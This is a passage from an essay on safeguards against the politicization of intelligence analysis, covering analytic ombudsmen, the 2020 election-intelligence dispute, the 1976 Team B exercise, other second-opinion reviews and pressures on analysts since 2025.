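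But a leader can use the same grounds against an analyst. Somebody will think almost any paper falls short of one of the nine broad standards, and the London experiments suggest that honest raters will often disagree about which papers do. An official who dislikes a conclusion can therefore attack its sourcing or its treatment of alternatives and present the attack as quality control. That possibility matters when judging the retractions that officials made under ICD 203 in 2026. A fair test would be whether the same official applies the standards as strictly to papers with welcome conclusions, but outsiders can judge that only if they can see both kinds of paper.

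## What can an analytic ombudsman do when analysts report pressure?

An analyst who refuses to change a judgement can cite the tradecraft standards, but may still need to take the complaint to someone outside the chain of command, and the analytic ombudsman has that role. An ombudsman can question the people involved, try to settle the dispute, recommend a remedy and sometimes inform Congress. But the laws behind the two main American offices do not give an ombudsman the power to stop a paper, correct it or publish a finding about it.

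### The two offices

Section 1020 of the 2004 reform law is the legal basis for the ODNI ombudsman's post. A separate statute in the U.S. Code, *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, creates an office inside the CIA.

| | ODNI ombudsman | CIA ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | The Director of National Intelligence | The CIA director, from the agency's current or former senior staff officers |
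| Open to | Analysts in ODNI | Any CIA officer or employee |
| May do | Advise analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries | Investigate complaints, decide whether politicization or bias occurred and recommend a remedy |
| Reports to Congress | None under section 1020, though another law requires a yearly report on complaints | Yearly on complaints and on the survey, quarterly on subjects at high risk of bias |
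| Surveys | None under section 1020; whoever runs ODNI's reviews of analysis must survey the whole intelligence community each year | A yearly survey of CIA staff |

The CIA ombudsman also has to monitor subjects at high risk of politicization and make sure that any change in the agency's position comes from sound analysis. In doing so, the ombudsman could catch a quiet change to an estimated probability that an evaluator of the finished paper would miss.

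The statute has gaps, however. If an employee complains of bias in the collection of intelligence, the ombudsman must pass the complaint to the official who supervises collection, who may be at fault. The congressional intelligence committees receive a description of each year's complaints and how the agency resolved them, but the statute does not require the ombudsman to send the committees the full report on any case.

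Neither law protects an ombudsman from dismissal. The ODNI ombudsman reports up a chain of command that may be the source of the pressure. Julia Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, calls this "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". Curlee, a former CIA analyst who served on the White House staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, wants Congress to let the ombudsman report directly to its committees and to require written notice before anyone removes them.

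### Central Command in 2015

Analysts can also complain to an inspector general, a department's internal investigator. In 2015 more than 50 analysts at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, supported a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general. They alleged that senior officials had altered reports to make the war against the Islamic State look more successful than it was.

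In a survey of the command that year, more than 65 percent of respondents believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted, according to The Intercept, citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. But respondents could have been thinking of politicization, a disagreement with an editor, or a conflict with the command's existing position. An analyst whose editor honestly thought a paper was weak could have answered yes, so the share who saw politicization could have been smaller but not larger.

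The inspector general reported in early 2017 that investigators had not substantiated the most serious allegation, that officials had falsified intelligence. The investigators did find that many analysts believed their leaders were trying to distort intelligence. By the time the report came out, about a year and a half had passed, and the president whose war policy was at issue had left office.

### A complaint about the 2020 election

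The fullest public account of an ombudsman at work concerns foreign threats to the 2020 presidential election. Analysts believed their superiors were delaying and rewriting papers to suit the White House. They first asked their managers for help, but almost all were dissatisfied with the response. They then went to their agencies' ombudsmen, three of whom took the matter to Barry Zulauf, who was the ODNI ombudsman.

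Zulauf had already begun a review when the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one on 29 October 2020. He interviewed analysts, managers and senior officials, granted anonymity to those who asked for it, and gathered emails. He did not interview Richard Grenell, who had been acting Director of National Intelligence that spring and had since left. He also did not interview anyone outside the intelligence community, including the White House officials whose reactions the agencies' leaders were trying to anticipate.

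Zulauf and his deputy then told John Ratcliffe, Grenell's successor, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law and intelligence directives. Zulauf said he had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe instead let the report go to the Senate unchanged. The analysts were fortunate that he did, since he was both Zulauf's superior and a subject of the inquiry.

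ODNI (2021) issued the report, signed by Zulauf, on 6 January 2021. It reached senators two months after the election. Ratcliffe accepted its recommendations that leaders put instructions in writing, forbid "backchannel intimidation tactics" and improve training, and that analysts of Russia and China spend time in each other's units. The report did not recommend correcting the disputed papers. Under the next director, Avril Haines, ODNI added lessons on politicization to its introductory course for analysts.

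The analysts got an honest account of what had happened and better training for their successors, but nothing that could have helped a reader before the vote. A president deciding whether to sabotage a Chinese laboratory might also act before an inquiry this long ended.

#### Different thresholds for Russia and China

Zulauf traced much of the dispute to inconsistent use of two words, "influence" and "interference". The National Intelligence Council had published definitions for Russian activity in June 2017, but few people besides the election specialists seemed to know them, and no equivalent existed for China. The Russia and China analysts also had different evidence about leaders' intentions and assigned confidence levels differently.

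Russia analysts reported clear and credible evidence that Moscow was trying to influence the election, while China analysts hesitated to describe Chinese actions as undue influence or interference. Policymakers saw that the two sets of reports differed in number, frequency and confidence, although the activities seemed to them very similar in their potential effects. Zulauf concluded that the differences were unintentional, because the two groups of analysts rarely compared methods.

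The policymakers' questions were therefore reasonable, and some of the changes that followed were probably justified. But leaders often did not explain the changes to analysts, who suspected political motives. The same confusion could arise over AI if one team judged China by its companies' released models and another judged the United States by models still in the laboratory.

#### Pressure from leaders

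Zulauf's most serious example was a set of talking points that accompanied a March 2020 statement by Bill Evanina, the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Evanina wrongly assumed that they represented the agencies' agreed view. Zulauf could find nobody who admitted writing them. The main drafters were not analysts and had not fully considered the analysts' objections.

In May the National Intelligence Council issued a memorandum on election threats. Its chairman had rewritten the opening to start with gaps in the intelligence. He defended this as good tradecraft, but CIA analysts thought it obscured what the agencies did know. Grenell then held the paper for weeks, and it went through editing that Zulauf said was apparently "politically motivated". When it came out, it differed sharply from what the agencies were writing elsewhere.

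In August, Ratcliffe insisted on adding material about China to another assessment, although he knew that analysts disagreed. "I know my conclusions are right, based on the intelligence that I see," he told Zulauf. As Zulauf accepted, a director may reach an analytic conclusion if the intelligence supports it. But in public, the director must distinguish a personal view from the agencies' agreed judgement. Analysts said Ratcliffe's statements in a newspaper article that October were a "gross misrepresentation" of that judgement.

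#### Pressure from analysts and their managers

Zulauf also criticized career China analysts, who seemed reluctant to have their work brought forward because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies and did not want to support them. He considered this a breach of the standard on political independence.

In October 2020, two national intelligence officers wrote a memorandum arguing that the majority had underrated Chinese activity. CIA managers pressed officers at the National Intelligence Council to withdraw their support for it. Some of those officers were on loan from the CIA and would have to return there, which gave the managers leverage over their careers. ODNI and the council published the memorandum anyway.

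Zulauf concluded that "there was politicization from above and below". His public evidence is stronger for the delay to the May memorandum, which he had emails documenting, than for the China analysts' motives. On their motives, the unclassified report gives only his summary of what they were "saying in effect", without quoting any of them, though he offered the committee classified details.

He also asked ODNI's evaluators to review the papers from January to October 2020 against the usual standards. They found no lack of objectivity and no politicization. The delays, unexplained changes and attempts to silence a dissent had all happened before publication, where only interviews and emails could reveal them. Grading the finished papers missed these problems, which is the best argument for having an ombudsman as well.

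#### How Ratcliffe used the report

The day after Zulauf signed the report, Ratcliffe cited its findings about China analysts and CIA managers in a memorandum arguing that the intelligence community had understated China's efforts to influence the election. Those findings gave him a legitimate reason to question how the majority had reached its view. But they did not show that the minority was right about Beijing, because people can use improper pressure to defend a correct conclusion. The report also described Ratcliffe's own insistence on adding the China material.

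### The records released in July 2026

The dispute returned on 16 July 2026, when President Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election and that parts of the government had suppressed intelligence about it. His administration declassified a large set of records. *US spy agencies split over China election intel* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes several of them.

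In the August 2020 assessment, the National Intelligence Council judged that Beijing wanted Trump to lose but was reluctant to attempt a large covert campaign that might backfire. In an October email, the council's director for election threat analysis told the agencies that he and the national intelligence officer for cyber planned to publish a different view. They believed China had begun, tentatively and on a small scale, to disparage Trump and influence how voters saw the election.

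The email fits Zulauf's account of the October dissent, which the Senate committee had received more than five years earlier. Together, the email and the account support the charge that officials tried to suppress a minority view, but the attempt failed and the view was modest. Other records concern an FBI report that the bureau recalled soon after circulating it. Officials then argued for weeks about its sources and credibility. The bureau may have recalled the report as proper quality control or to suppress awkward findings, and the recall alone does not show which.

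The release also included a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party decided in mid-2018 to defeat Trump. That claim goes much further than the October dissent. The intelligence community's agreed conclusion had been that Beijing "did not intend to try to affect the election". As Curlee points out, the note has no date, authoring office or description of its sources, so a reader cannot tell how much weight it deserves.

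House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) warned in a letter dated the day of the address that such a release would be another attempt to revive debunked claims about 2020. Zulauf's inquiry had ended in advice about training and communication, but Trump ordered ODNI, the CIA, the FBI and the Justice Department to investigate how officials had handled the intelligence. Involving the FBI and the Justice Department increases the danger to people named in the old records and gives today's analysts a reason to avoid putting a dissent or complaint in writing.

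### Analysts who do not complain

An ombudsman who relies on complaints learns of pressure only when somebody is willing to report it. The RAND study found that when intelligence agencies introduce bias themselves, they tend to do so through self-censorship, which may leave no altered draft for an ombudsman to find. An anonymous survey is more likely to detect it.

In July 2026 Shane Harris of The Atlantic described the latest survey by the CIA's ombudsman. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes his report that the number of employees worried that political influence was undermining objective analysis had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. Some respondents felt pressed to reach preferred conclusions. Others objected to the president's habit of misrepresenting intelligence in public and to the revocation of more than three dozen current and former officials'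 security clearances, according to Raw Story's summary of the same article, *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026).

The CIA has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was. Harris relied on several people familiar with the results who asked not to be named. The survey was voluntary, and it is not clear how many of the thousands of eligible employees responded. Worried analysts may have been especially keen to answer or especially afraid to, so the results could overstate or understate the concern. The account is still credible evidence that some analysts feel pressure, but it does not establish how common the feeling is or whether any particular estimate changed.

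Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, gave a similar account in The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026). After reviewing a survey required by law, he said that the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025 and that there was evidence analysts were hesitating to write on controversial topics. He did not identify the survey, so he may be describing the same CIA results rather than independently confirming them. Himes is also preparing to investigate the administration and has a political interest in the answer. But the CIA statute entitles his committee to the ombudsman's survey results, so members of both parties can check what he and Harris have reported.

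### The ODNI post after the 2025 cuts

The ODNI ombudsman still exists in law. Congress referred to the post by name in December 2025, when it changed the rules for the yearly report on complaints. In July 2026, Curlee also wrote about the office as one that still existed.

Neither reference shows that anyone now holds the post. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, cut ODNI's staff by about 40 percent in 2025, and it is unclear whether the ombudsman's office kept any staff. The appointment is now up to Jay Clayton, whom House Intelligence Committee Democrats addressed as Director of National Intelligence in a letter before the November 2026 elections. Section 1020 requires a director to name one individual but sets no minimum staff, so Clayton could comply by giving the title to an official with other duties. Even with a deputy, Zulauf did not finish the inquiry until after the 2020 election.

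## What did Team B do in 1976, and when does a second opinion help?

A second opinion tests a judgement itself, whereas an ombudsman looks into how analysts reached it. Section 1017 of the 2004 reform law calls on the intelligence agencies to conduct such tests where appropriate, but outsiders can conduct them too. The best-known American attempt took place in 1976, when three panels of outsiders, together known as Team B, re-examined parts of the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The government's own analysts became Team A. This was competitive analysis, in which a second team works from the same evidence as the first.

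### The charge of underestimation

In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the journal *Foreign Policy* that American officials had for years underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. He was right about the 1960s. The 1964 estimate was 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union had 1,371 by then. Even the Air Force, which dissented because it thought the forecast was too low, predicted no more than 900. These figures come from the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter by the former intelligence analyst and diplomat Raymond Garthoff. Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

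But the same agencies had made the opposite mistake between 1959 and 1961, when they greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. By the time Wohlstetter wrote, an arms control agreement had capped the number of missiles, and the dispute had shifted to what the Soviet Union meant to do with them.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose successor reviewed CIA reports in 2026, took up the charge. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, proposed a competitive analysis to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the proposal, with the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs. He doubted that a temporary group could produce a more thorough assessment than the whole intelligence community, according to Military Wiki's *Team B*. Colby persuaded Ford that the board should first examine an estimate already in progress.

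The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was fighting a challenge from his party's right for the presidential nomination. The historian Giordana Pulcini concludes in *Breaking the ONE* that this challenge led Ford to give in. Bush consented, and board members helped choose the outsiders.

### Three panels, two kinds of question

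One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another studied Soviet defences against low-flying bombers. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means this third panel. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran official and critic of arms control talks with Moscow; Daniel Graham, a general who had recently headed the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

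Team B acknowledged in the introduction to *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the organisers had deliberately picked members known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel's task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies had estimated. It had twelve weeks, which it admitted was not enough.

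At the panel's first meeting, on 18 August 1976, the members agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Pipes told them that the board had not fixed the panel's mandate and that this was perhaps just as well. A week later he said that if the panel reached a different interpretation, it should make the strongest possible case for it.

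The members sometimes disagreed in private. Graham thought the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a side benefit. John Vogt, a retired Air Force general, thought they would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make Washington hesitate. The published summary describes Soviet leaders who seem to have concluded that a nuclear war could be fought and won, and it does not record Vogt's view.

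### What the panel on objectives argued

The panel mainly accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival thinks as one's own side does. American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence. According to the panel, the analysts took for granted that Soviet leaders agreed, wanted parity with the United States, and would prefer to spend on civilians once they had it.

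It blamed this habit on the kind of evidence analysts trusted. Satellites and listening posts supplied "hard" data about weapons, while "soft" data about purposes came from speeches, military journals and the occasional human source. Analysts who neglected the soft data still had to assume some purpose to interpret the hard data, and they fell back on an American one.

The panel also complained that analysts judged each Soviet weapon separately and so missed the combined effect of missiles, air defences, buried command posts and civilian shelters. Another complaint was that analysts slipped unsupported comparisons of American and Soviet strength into their summaries. For example, an estimate might dismiss Soviet air defences as ineffective without showing how American bombers would get past them.

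The panel concluded that Moscow sought superiority in every branch of its forces and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. It also suspected that awareness of arms control policy had influenced the estimates, though it did not claim that anyone had ordered a particular judgement.

The intelligence community's own staff reviewed these charges in a draft dated February 1977, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*. The staff went through estimates back to 1960 and upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. They agreed that too few analysts had time to study Soviet documents in depth, partly because officials kept asking for hard facts. They found reasonable support for only about half of the comparisons of strength in several recent estimates. But they found no sign that political pressure had produced the low missile forecasts, and they said Team B's alternative view was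 "asserted, not documented". Team B had shown that the estimates rested on weak assumptions about Soviet motives, but it had not shown that its own assumptions were any better.

### The leaks and the Senate's findings

Team B delivered its report on 21 December 1976, after Ford lost the election. Five days later *The New York Times* described the exercise, and one press account claimed that the outsiders had reversed the official estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) calls that claim incorrect. Work on the 1976 estimate had begun before the panels existed. The exercise had a more modest effect on later practice. Bush promised, for instance, that future estimates would label comparisons of American and Soviet strength and explain their basis.

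Nobody established who had leaked. On 2 December Pipes had told his colleagues that he would press the board to give the report the widest possible audience, while Wolfowitz had worried that selective leaks would discredit it, but neither remark shows who was responsible.

The committee examined only the procedure and declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. It considered outside review of estimates legitimate and wanted more of it. It found the two technical panels the most rewarding part of the exercise, because the outsiders and the government's analysts had each conceded points to the other. The panel on Soviet objectives had little such exchange with the analysts. The committee found that the choice of members had "predetermined" that panel's conclusions, and that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although it had agreed to write alternatives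 to parts of the new one.

The agencies had made mistakes too. They sent relatively junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. The organisers cast Team A as the doves, although it included military analysts with quite different views. The committee recommended that future outside panels be broadly representative and that whoever commissioned them supervise them more closely.

Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to force a bleaker estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop defended it, and Wallop pointed out that nobody can rate the quality of two opposing estimates while refusing to ask which is accurate. In 1978 few people could have answered that question, but much more is known now.

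### Checking the claims

The panel on objectives thought that the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defence, wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*) that the Soviets had deployed 235 by then. The panel also stressed that the Backfire could have the range to attack the United States if it refuelled in the air. It acknowledged evidence against such a role, as the Soviets had few tanker aircraft and held few refuelling exercises, but suggested that they had designed the bomber for both regional and intercontinental missions. They deployed it for regional missions, as the CIA had expected.

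Korb also accuses Team B of believing in a "stealthy" Soviet submarine without evidence, but the passage is about whether the Soviets could detect *American* submarines. The official estimate was that they had little chance of tracking them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to a large Soviet research programme on ways of finding submarines without using sound, and said it was "difficult to understand" why no working system had appeared. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some, thus treating a lack of evidence as a reason for suspicion. No such system capable of threatening the American fleet has come to light since. The panel had a better case for requesting a review by scientists with no stake in the answer, because the Navy kept much of the evidence to itself.

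The panel suspected that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could also shoot down ballistic missiles. Garthoff's CIA chapter says such speculation about the SA-5, the main candidate, was incorrect. The panel also called the scale of Soviet work on lasers and particle beams "difficult to overestimate". American scientists and members of Congress who visited the Sary Shagan test site in 1989 found lasers far too weak to serve as weapons.

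The panel did cite one striking new fact, which was that the agencies had just roughly doubled their estimate of Soviet military spending. Team B took this as proof that the economy placed no real limit on the build-up of strategic forces, then or in the foreseeable future. But the estimate rose mostly because Soviet factories were less efficient than analysts had believed, so the same weapons cost more. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since about 1976.

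#### The technical panels

The Senate committee praised the technical panels, but good procedure did not guarantee a good answer. In September 1976 Roland Herbst explained the accuracy panel's work to the other two panels. A missile's accuracy depended on the quality of its guidance system, and there were no data on the guidance systems of the two largest new missiles. His panel still believed Soviet instruments were better than the estimate allowed, partly because the Soviets were working so hard on them.

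Official estimates after 1976 moved in the panel's direction, generally putting the new missiles' typical miss distance at about 400 metres, down from 470. The change was small, but it made American missile silos look more vulnerable. In 1985 American analysts decided that one of these missiles, the SS-19, was less accurate than they had thought. Soviet documents that the researcher Pavel Podvig described in 2008 indicate that the early versions of the new missiles were considerably less accurate than the Americans had assumed. The exchange between outsiders and insiders was civil and expert, but it moved the estimate away from the truth because neither side had the measurement needed to settle the question.

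The air defence panel thought Soviet defences could probably cut the number of American bombers getting through to 10 or 15 percent of the original force, an estimate that was never tested in war. The panel's members admitted they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

### The case for Team B

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, defended the exercise as correcting a mistake much more serious than miscounting bombers. In the 1960s American strategy came to depend on mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that peace is safest when each side can destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Pipes blamed scientists for the doctrine's dominance. They believed that deterrence was the only rational use of nuclear weapons, and therefore assumed that Soviet leaders agreed or soon would, as Soviet scientists told them at friendly conferences.

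Pipes argued that anyone who read Soviet military journals would have learned otherwise. He treated the journals as official opinion because censors controlled them tightly, and they carried discussions of how to win a nuclear war, including by striking first. Soviet conduct was consistent with those discussions. After drawing level with the United States by 1969, the Soviet Union deployed missiles with many warheads. Pipes thought these missiles were so accurate and powerful that their only purpose could be to destroy American missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union also built air defences, civil defences and a missile defence around Moscow, although mutual assured destruction requires each side to stay vulnerable.

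Moynihan answered the complaint about the panel's membership by arguing that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. A similar panel set up in 1962 to examine the overestimates of Soviet missiles, he said, would rightly have consisted of sceptics about the "missile gap". He added that committees drift towards consensus, and that people who dislike an outside panel's findings will always call it biased.

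Much of this defence holds up. The estimates had misread Soviet thinking, and the government's own staff said so within weeks. The Soviet general staff did plan for fighting a nuclear war, but that does not mean it believed it could win one. After the Cold War, the contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. According to the summary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be, and a 1968 Defence Ministry study had found that Moscow could not win one even by striking first. The Soviet defence industry had done much to drive the build-up, and American analysts who missed its influence read too much aggression into the number of weapons.

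Former officials of a defeated state have reasons to present themselves as peaceful, so their testimony is not conclusive. Still, it supports half of Team B's case, that American analysts had failed to understand how the Soviet leadership made decisions. Pipes's panel then made a similar mistake by treating the arsenal as the product of a single grand strategy, when part of it was built because factories wanted orders.

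Later errors in the annual estimates also count against Team B. Korb cites a 1989 review which found that the estimates had substantially overstated the Soviet threat. Team B was not the only cause, since estimates had already grown more pessimistic before 1976. But it pushed the agencies to correct for underestimating the threat when they were already doing so themselves.

In March 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reprinted long extracts from Team B's report and argued that analysts still make the mistakes Team B identified. The extracts include the panel's statement that it tried to be objective, but omit the sentence before it, in which the panel said that the organisers had chosen its members for their sombre views.

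### Other second opinions

#### The Rumsfeld Commission, 1998

In 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would develop or acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. Republicans in Congress who wanted a national missile defence objected, and Congress created a nine-member commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Ford's secretary of defence. Korb treats the commission as a revival of Team B, and Wolfowitz was a member of both.

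Unlike Pipes's panel, the commission had members nominated by leaders of both parties in Congress. One member was Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of missile defence. In July 1998 the members agreed unanimously that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, and that Washington might not know about the decision for several years. The findings were harder to dismiss as advocacy because people who disagreed about missile defence had signed them. Garwin publicly objected when supporters of missile defence presented the report as an endorsement.

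Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan, which seemed to prove the commission right. But North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017, and neither had Iran by then. The 1995 judgement, which covered the period to 2010, held up. The commission's forecast cannot be scored in the same way, because its five-year period began with a secret decision whose date is unknown. Its forecast was about what a country *could* do, while the 1995 estimate was about what was likely. When the agencies adopted the "could" approach in their next major estimate, in 1999, some analysts objected that it gave too much weight to developments that might be implausible.

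#### The Pentagon's Iraq group, 2002

After the attacks of September 2001, a small group under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, began rereading intelligence reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In 2002 Feith's staff turned the results into a briefing that described a "mature symbiotic relationship" between the two. The CIA's analysts had seen the same reports and did not believe they showed such a close relationship.

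Feith's staff gave the briefing to Rumsfeld, who was again secretary of defence, and in August to George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. In September they gave it to senior White House staff, with a slide criticising how the intelligence agencies assessed the evidence. They had left that slide out when they briefed Tenet, so White House officials heard criticism of the CIA's methods that the CIA had had no chance to answer.

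In February 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the work was not illegal or unauthorised, but was "inappropriate" because the briefings did not clearly show where they departed from the agencies' agreed view. Feith replied that policymakers are entitled to challenge intelligence and that his superiors had asked for the work. He was right that policymakers may challenge intelligence, but the briefings did harm by giving people who were about to decide on a war one side's reading of raw reports without marking it as a minority view.

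#### Bin Laden's compound, 2011

By early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but it had no photograph of him there. The officer leading the search put the probability at about 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at about 60 percent and reminded President Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger.

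In the last days before the decision, Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, asked analysts who had not worked on the case to look for other explanations. Their lowest estimate of the chance that bin Laden was there was about 40 percent, but they found no explanation that fitted the evidence better than his presence. Obama heard all the estimates together, said the odds were about even, and ordered the raid that killed bin Laden.

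We can't tell from one success whether 95 percent was a better estimate than 40 percent. The review was useful because the president learned, while he could still act on it, that competent people who had read the same file were much less sure. He could weigh the raid on the assumption that it might well find nobody.

#### Israel's devil's advocate office

Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973 because its leaders were convinced that Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft and missiles. Afterwards it set up a permanent office to argue against its own conclusions. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division whose papers the office criticises, described its methods in a 2007 Brookings Institution paper. Experienced officers write papers opposing the prevailing assessment and send them to the head of military intelligence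 and the main decision-makers. They do not need permission from the analysts they criticise.

The arrangement protects dissenters' careers because dissent is their job, but readers may come to discount their objections for the same reason. The office was still operating on 7 October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel. As in 1973, senior officers had been confident that the enemy did not want a war.

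### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether a critic's sincerity matters. Small groups discussed compensation for an injured person. In some groups, one member sincerely disagreed with the rest. In others, the experimenters openly assigned a member to argue the same position as a devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the advocate was known to believe in the position.

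Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reached a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who worked on a decision in groups of three. Groups that agree tend to ask for information supporting the choice they already favour. Including a member who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did. The researchers attributed much of the effect to groups with real disagreement being less sure of themselves, which led them to search for information more fairly.

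An assigned critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups given a devil's advocate generally did better than groups given only an expert's recommendation. But none of these experiments involved secret evidence, career risks or a president with a preferred answer. Nemeth's group also measured the quantity and quality of ideas, not whether people judged a hidden fact correctly.

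The members of Pipes's panel on objectives were sincere dissenters, the kind the experiments suggest using. But in the experiments, the dissenter and the majority are in the same group and have to respond to each other. The panel's members all dissented in the same direction and wrote among themselves, so their view was the majority view within the panel.

### When a second opinion helps

The reviews differed on four points that somebody could settle before work began:

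| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Question | Exchange with the first team | Who saw the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, technical panels | Bush's representatives and the advisory board | How good are Soviet missile accuracy and air defence? | Real give and take | The board and senior officials |
| Team B, objectives panel | The same, from known pessimists | Can a good case be made for a graver threat? | Formal debate, little movement | The same, then the press in garbled form |
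| Rumsfeld Commission | Leaders of both parties in Congress | How great is the missile threat? | Briefings from the agencies, whose reply came in later estimates | Congress, and the public in summary |
| Pentagon group | The policy office it served | What links Iraq to al-Qaeda? | Partial; the CIA did not see all the criticism | Senior officials |
| Bin Laden review | The head of a separate intelligence centre | Is bin Laden in the house? | The president heard both | The president and his advisers |
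| Israeli office | Military intelligence | Why might the current assessment be wrong? | Written challenges | The intelligence chief and decision-makers |

**The people who want a particular answer should not choose the reviewers.** Feith's staff worked for an office with a policy to promote, and members of the advisory board that had already declared the estimates too low helped pick Team B. Moynihan was right that a panel needs people who disagree with the official view, but they need not all disagree in the same direction. Organisers could include people who think the estimate too alarming as well as people who think it too mild, and record why they chose each. A conclusion that both kinds of critic accept, as in 1998, deserves more attention than one that all the members held beforehand.

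**Reviewers should address a question that the evidence could answer either way.** A skilled panel can nearly always make "a good case" that a rival is more dangerous than it seems, so making that case tells the reader little. Asking whether a Chinese laboratory *could* be hiding a much stronger AI model has the same weakness, because the answer is always yes. A failure to find the model can even be taken as a sign of good concealment, as happened with the submarine detectors. Reviewers should instead estimate how likely it is that such a model exists, and say what they would expect to see by a given date if it did.

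**Each side should have to answer the other, in writing and at similar rank.** Team B proposed that future panels of outsiders send their reports straight to the president, and that the agencies be allowed to criticise the reports afterwards but not revise them. The ban on revision is sensible because it stops an agency from softening criticism of its own work. But a president may act before the agencies' criticism arrives. The agencies' reply should therefore reach the president with the report, as should a short list of the remaining disagreements and the evidence that would settle each one.

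**Everyone who sees the challenge should also see the estimate and the reply.** Neither the White House officials briefed in September 2002 nor newspaper readers in December 1976 had all three. At Team B's last recorded meeting, Wolfowitz suggested marking each paragraph's classification so that the government could publish the unclassified ones, but he dropped the idea after hearing that the CIA did not normally do this. Publishing the unclassified parts of the estimate and the challenge together would make a one-sided leak less effective, although an official could still leak the secret parts.

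A review that meets all four conditions can still be wrong, as the accuracy panel was. Team B sensibly recommended that each major estimate include an annex comparing the past two to ten years of judgements on the subject with what had happened. Analysts who had not worked on those estimates would write it. The annex should also cover the outside panels' judgements, since otherwise only the agencies would have to account for their mistakes.

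## Have the safeguards held since 2025?

Since taking office in January 2025, the second Trump administration has removed officials who oversaw unwelcome estimates, cut the office in charge of analytic standards, and withdrawn CIA papers, citing those standards. The safeguards have protected the wording of estimates better than the jobs of the people responsible for them. In several cases, though, only the order of events is public, so outsiders have to infer why someone was removed.

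### The Tren de Aragua assessment

In early 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request as a White House official, recalls that its wording came from Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. The wording nearly matched a condition in the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the government remove citizens of a country that is invading the United States. A "yes" answer would have supported deporting alleged gang members without the usual legal process.

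In a memorandum dated 26 February, the council concluded that Nicolás Maduro's government was not directing the gang. On 15 March Trump invoked the act anyway, declaring that the gang was operating at the government's direction. Nobody had distorted the estimate, but the president was not obliged to follow it. The public learned of the contradiction five days later, when *The New York Times* reported the memorandum's conclusion. The Justice Department opened a leak investigation the next day.

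Emails described by Savage, Barnes and Haberman of the *Times* show that on 24 March Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the assessment so that it reflected "basic common sense". On 3 April Kent asked for a rewrite "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or Trump). He also wanted more on President Biden's border policies, adding, "I understand some may view this as political, but it's not."

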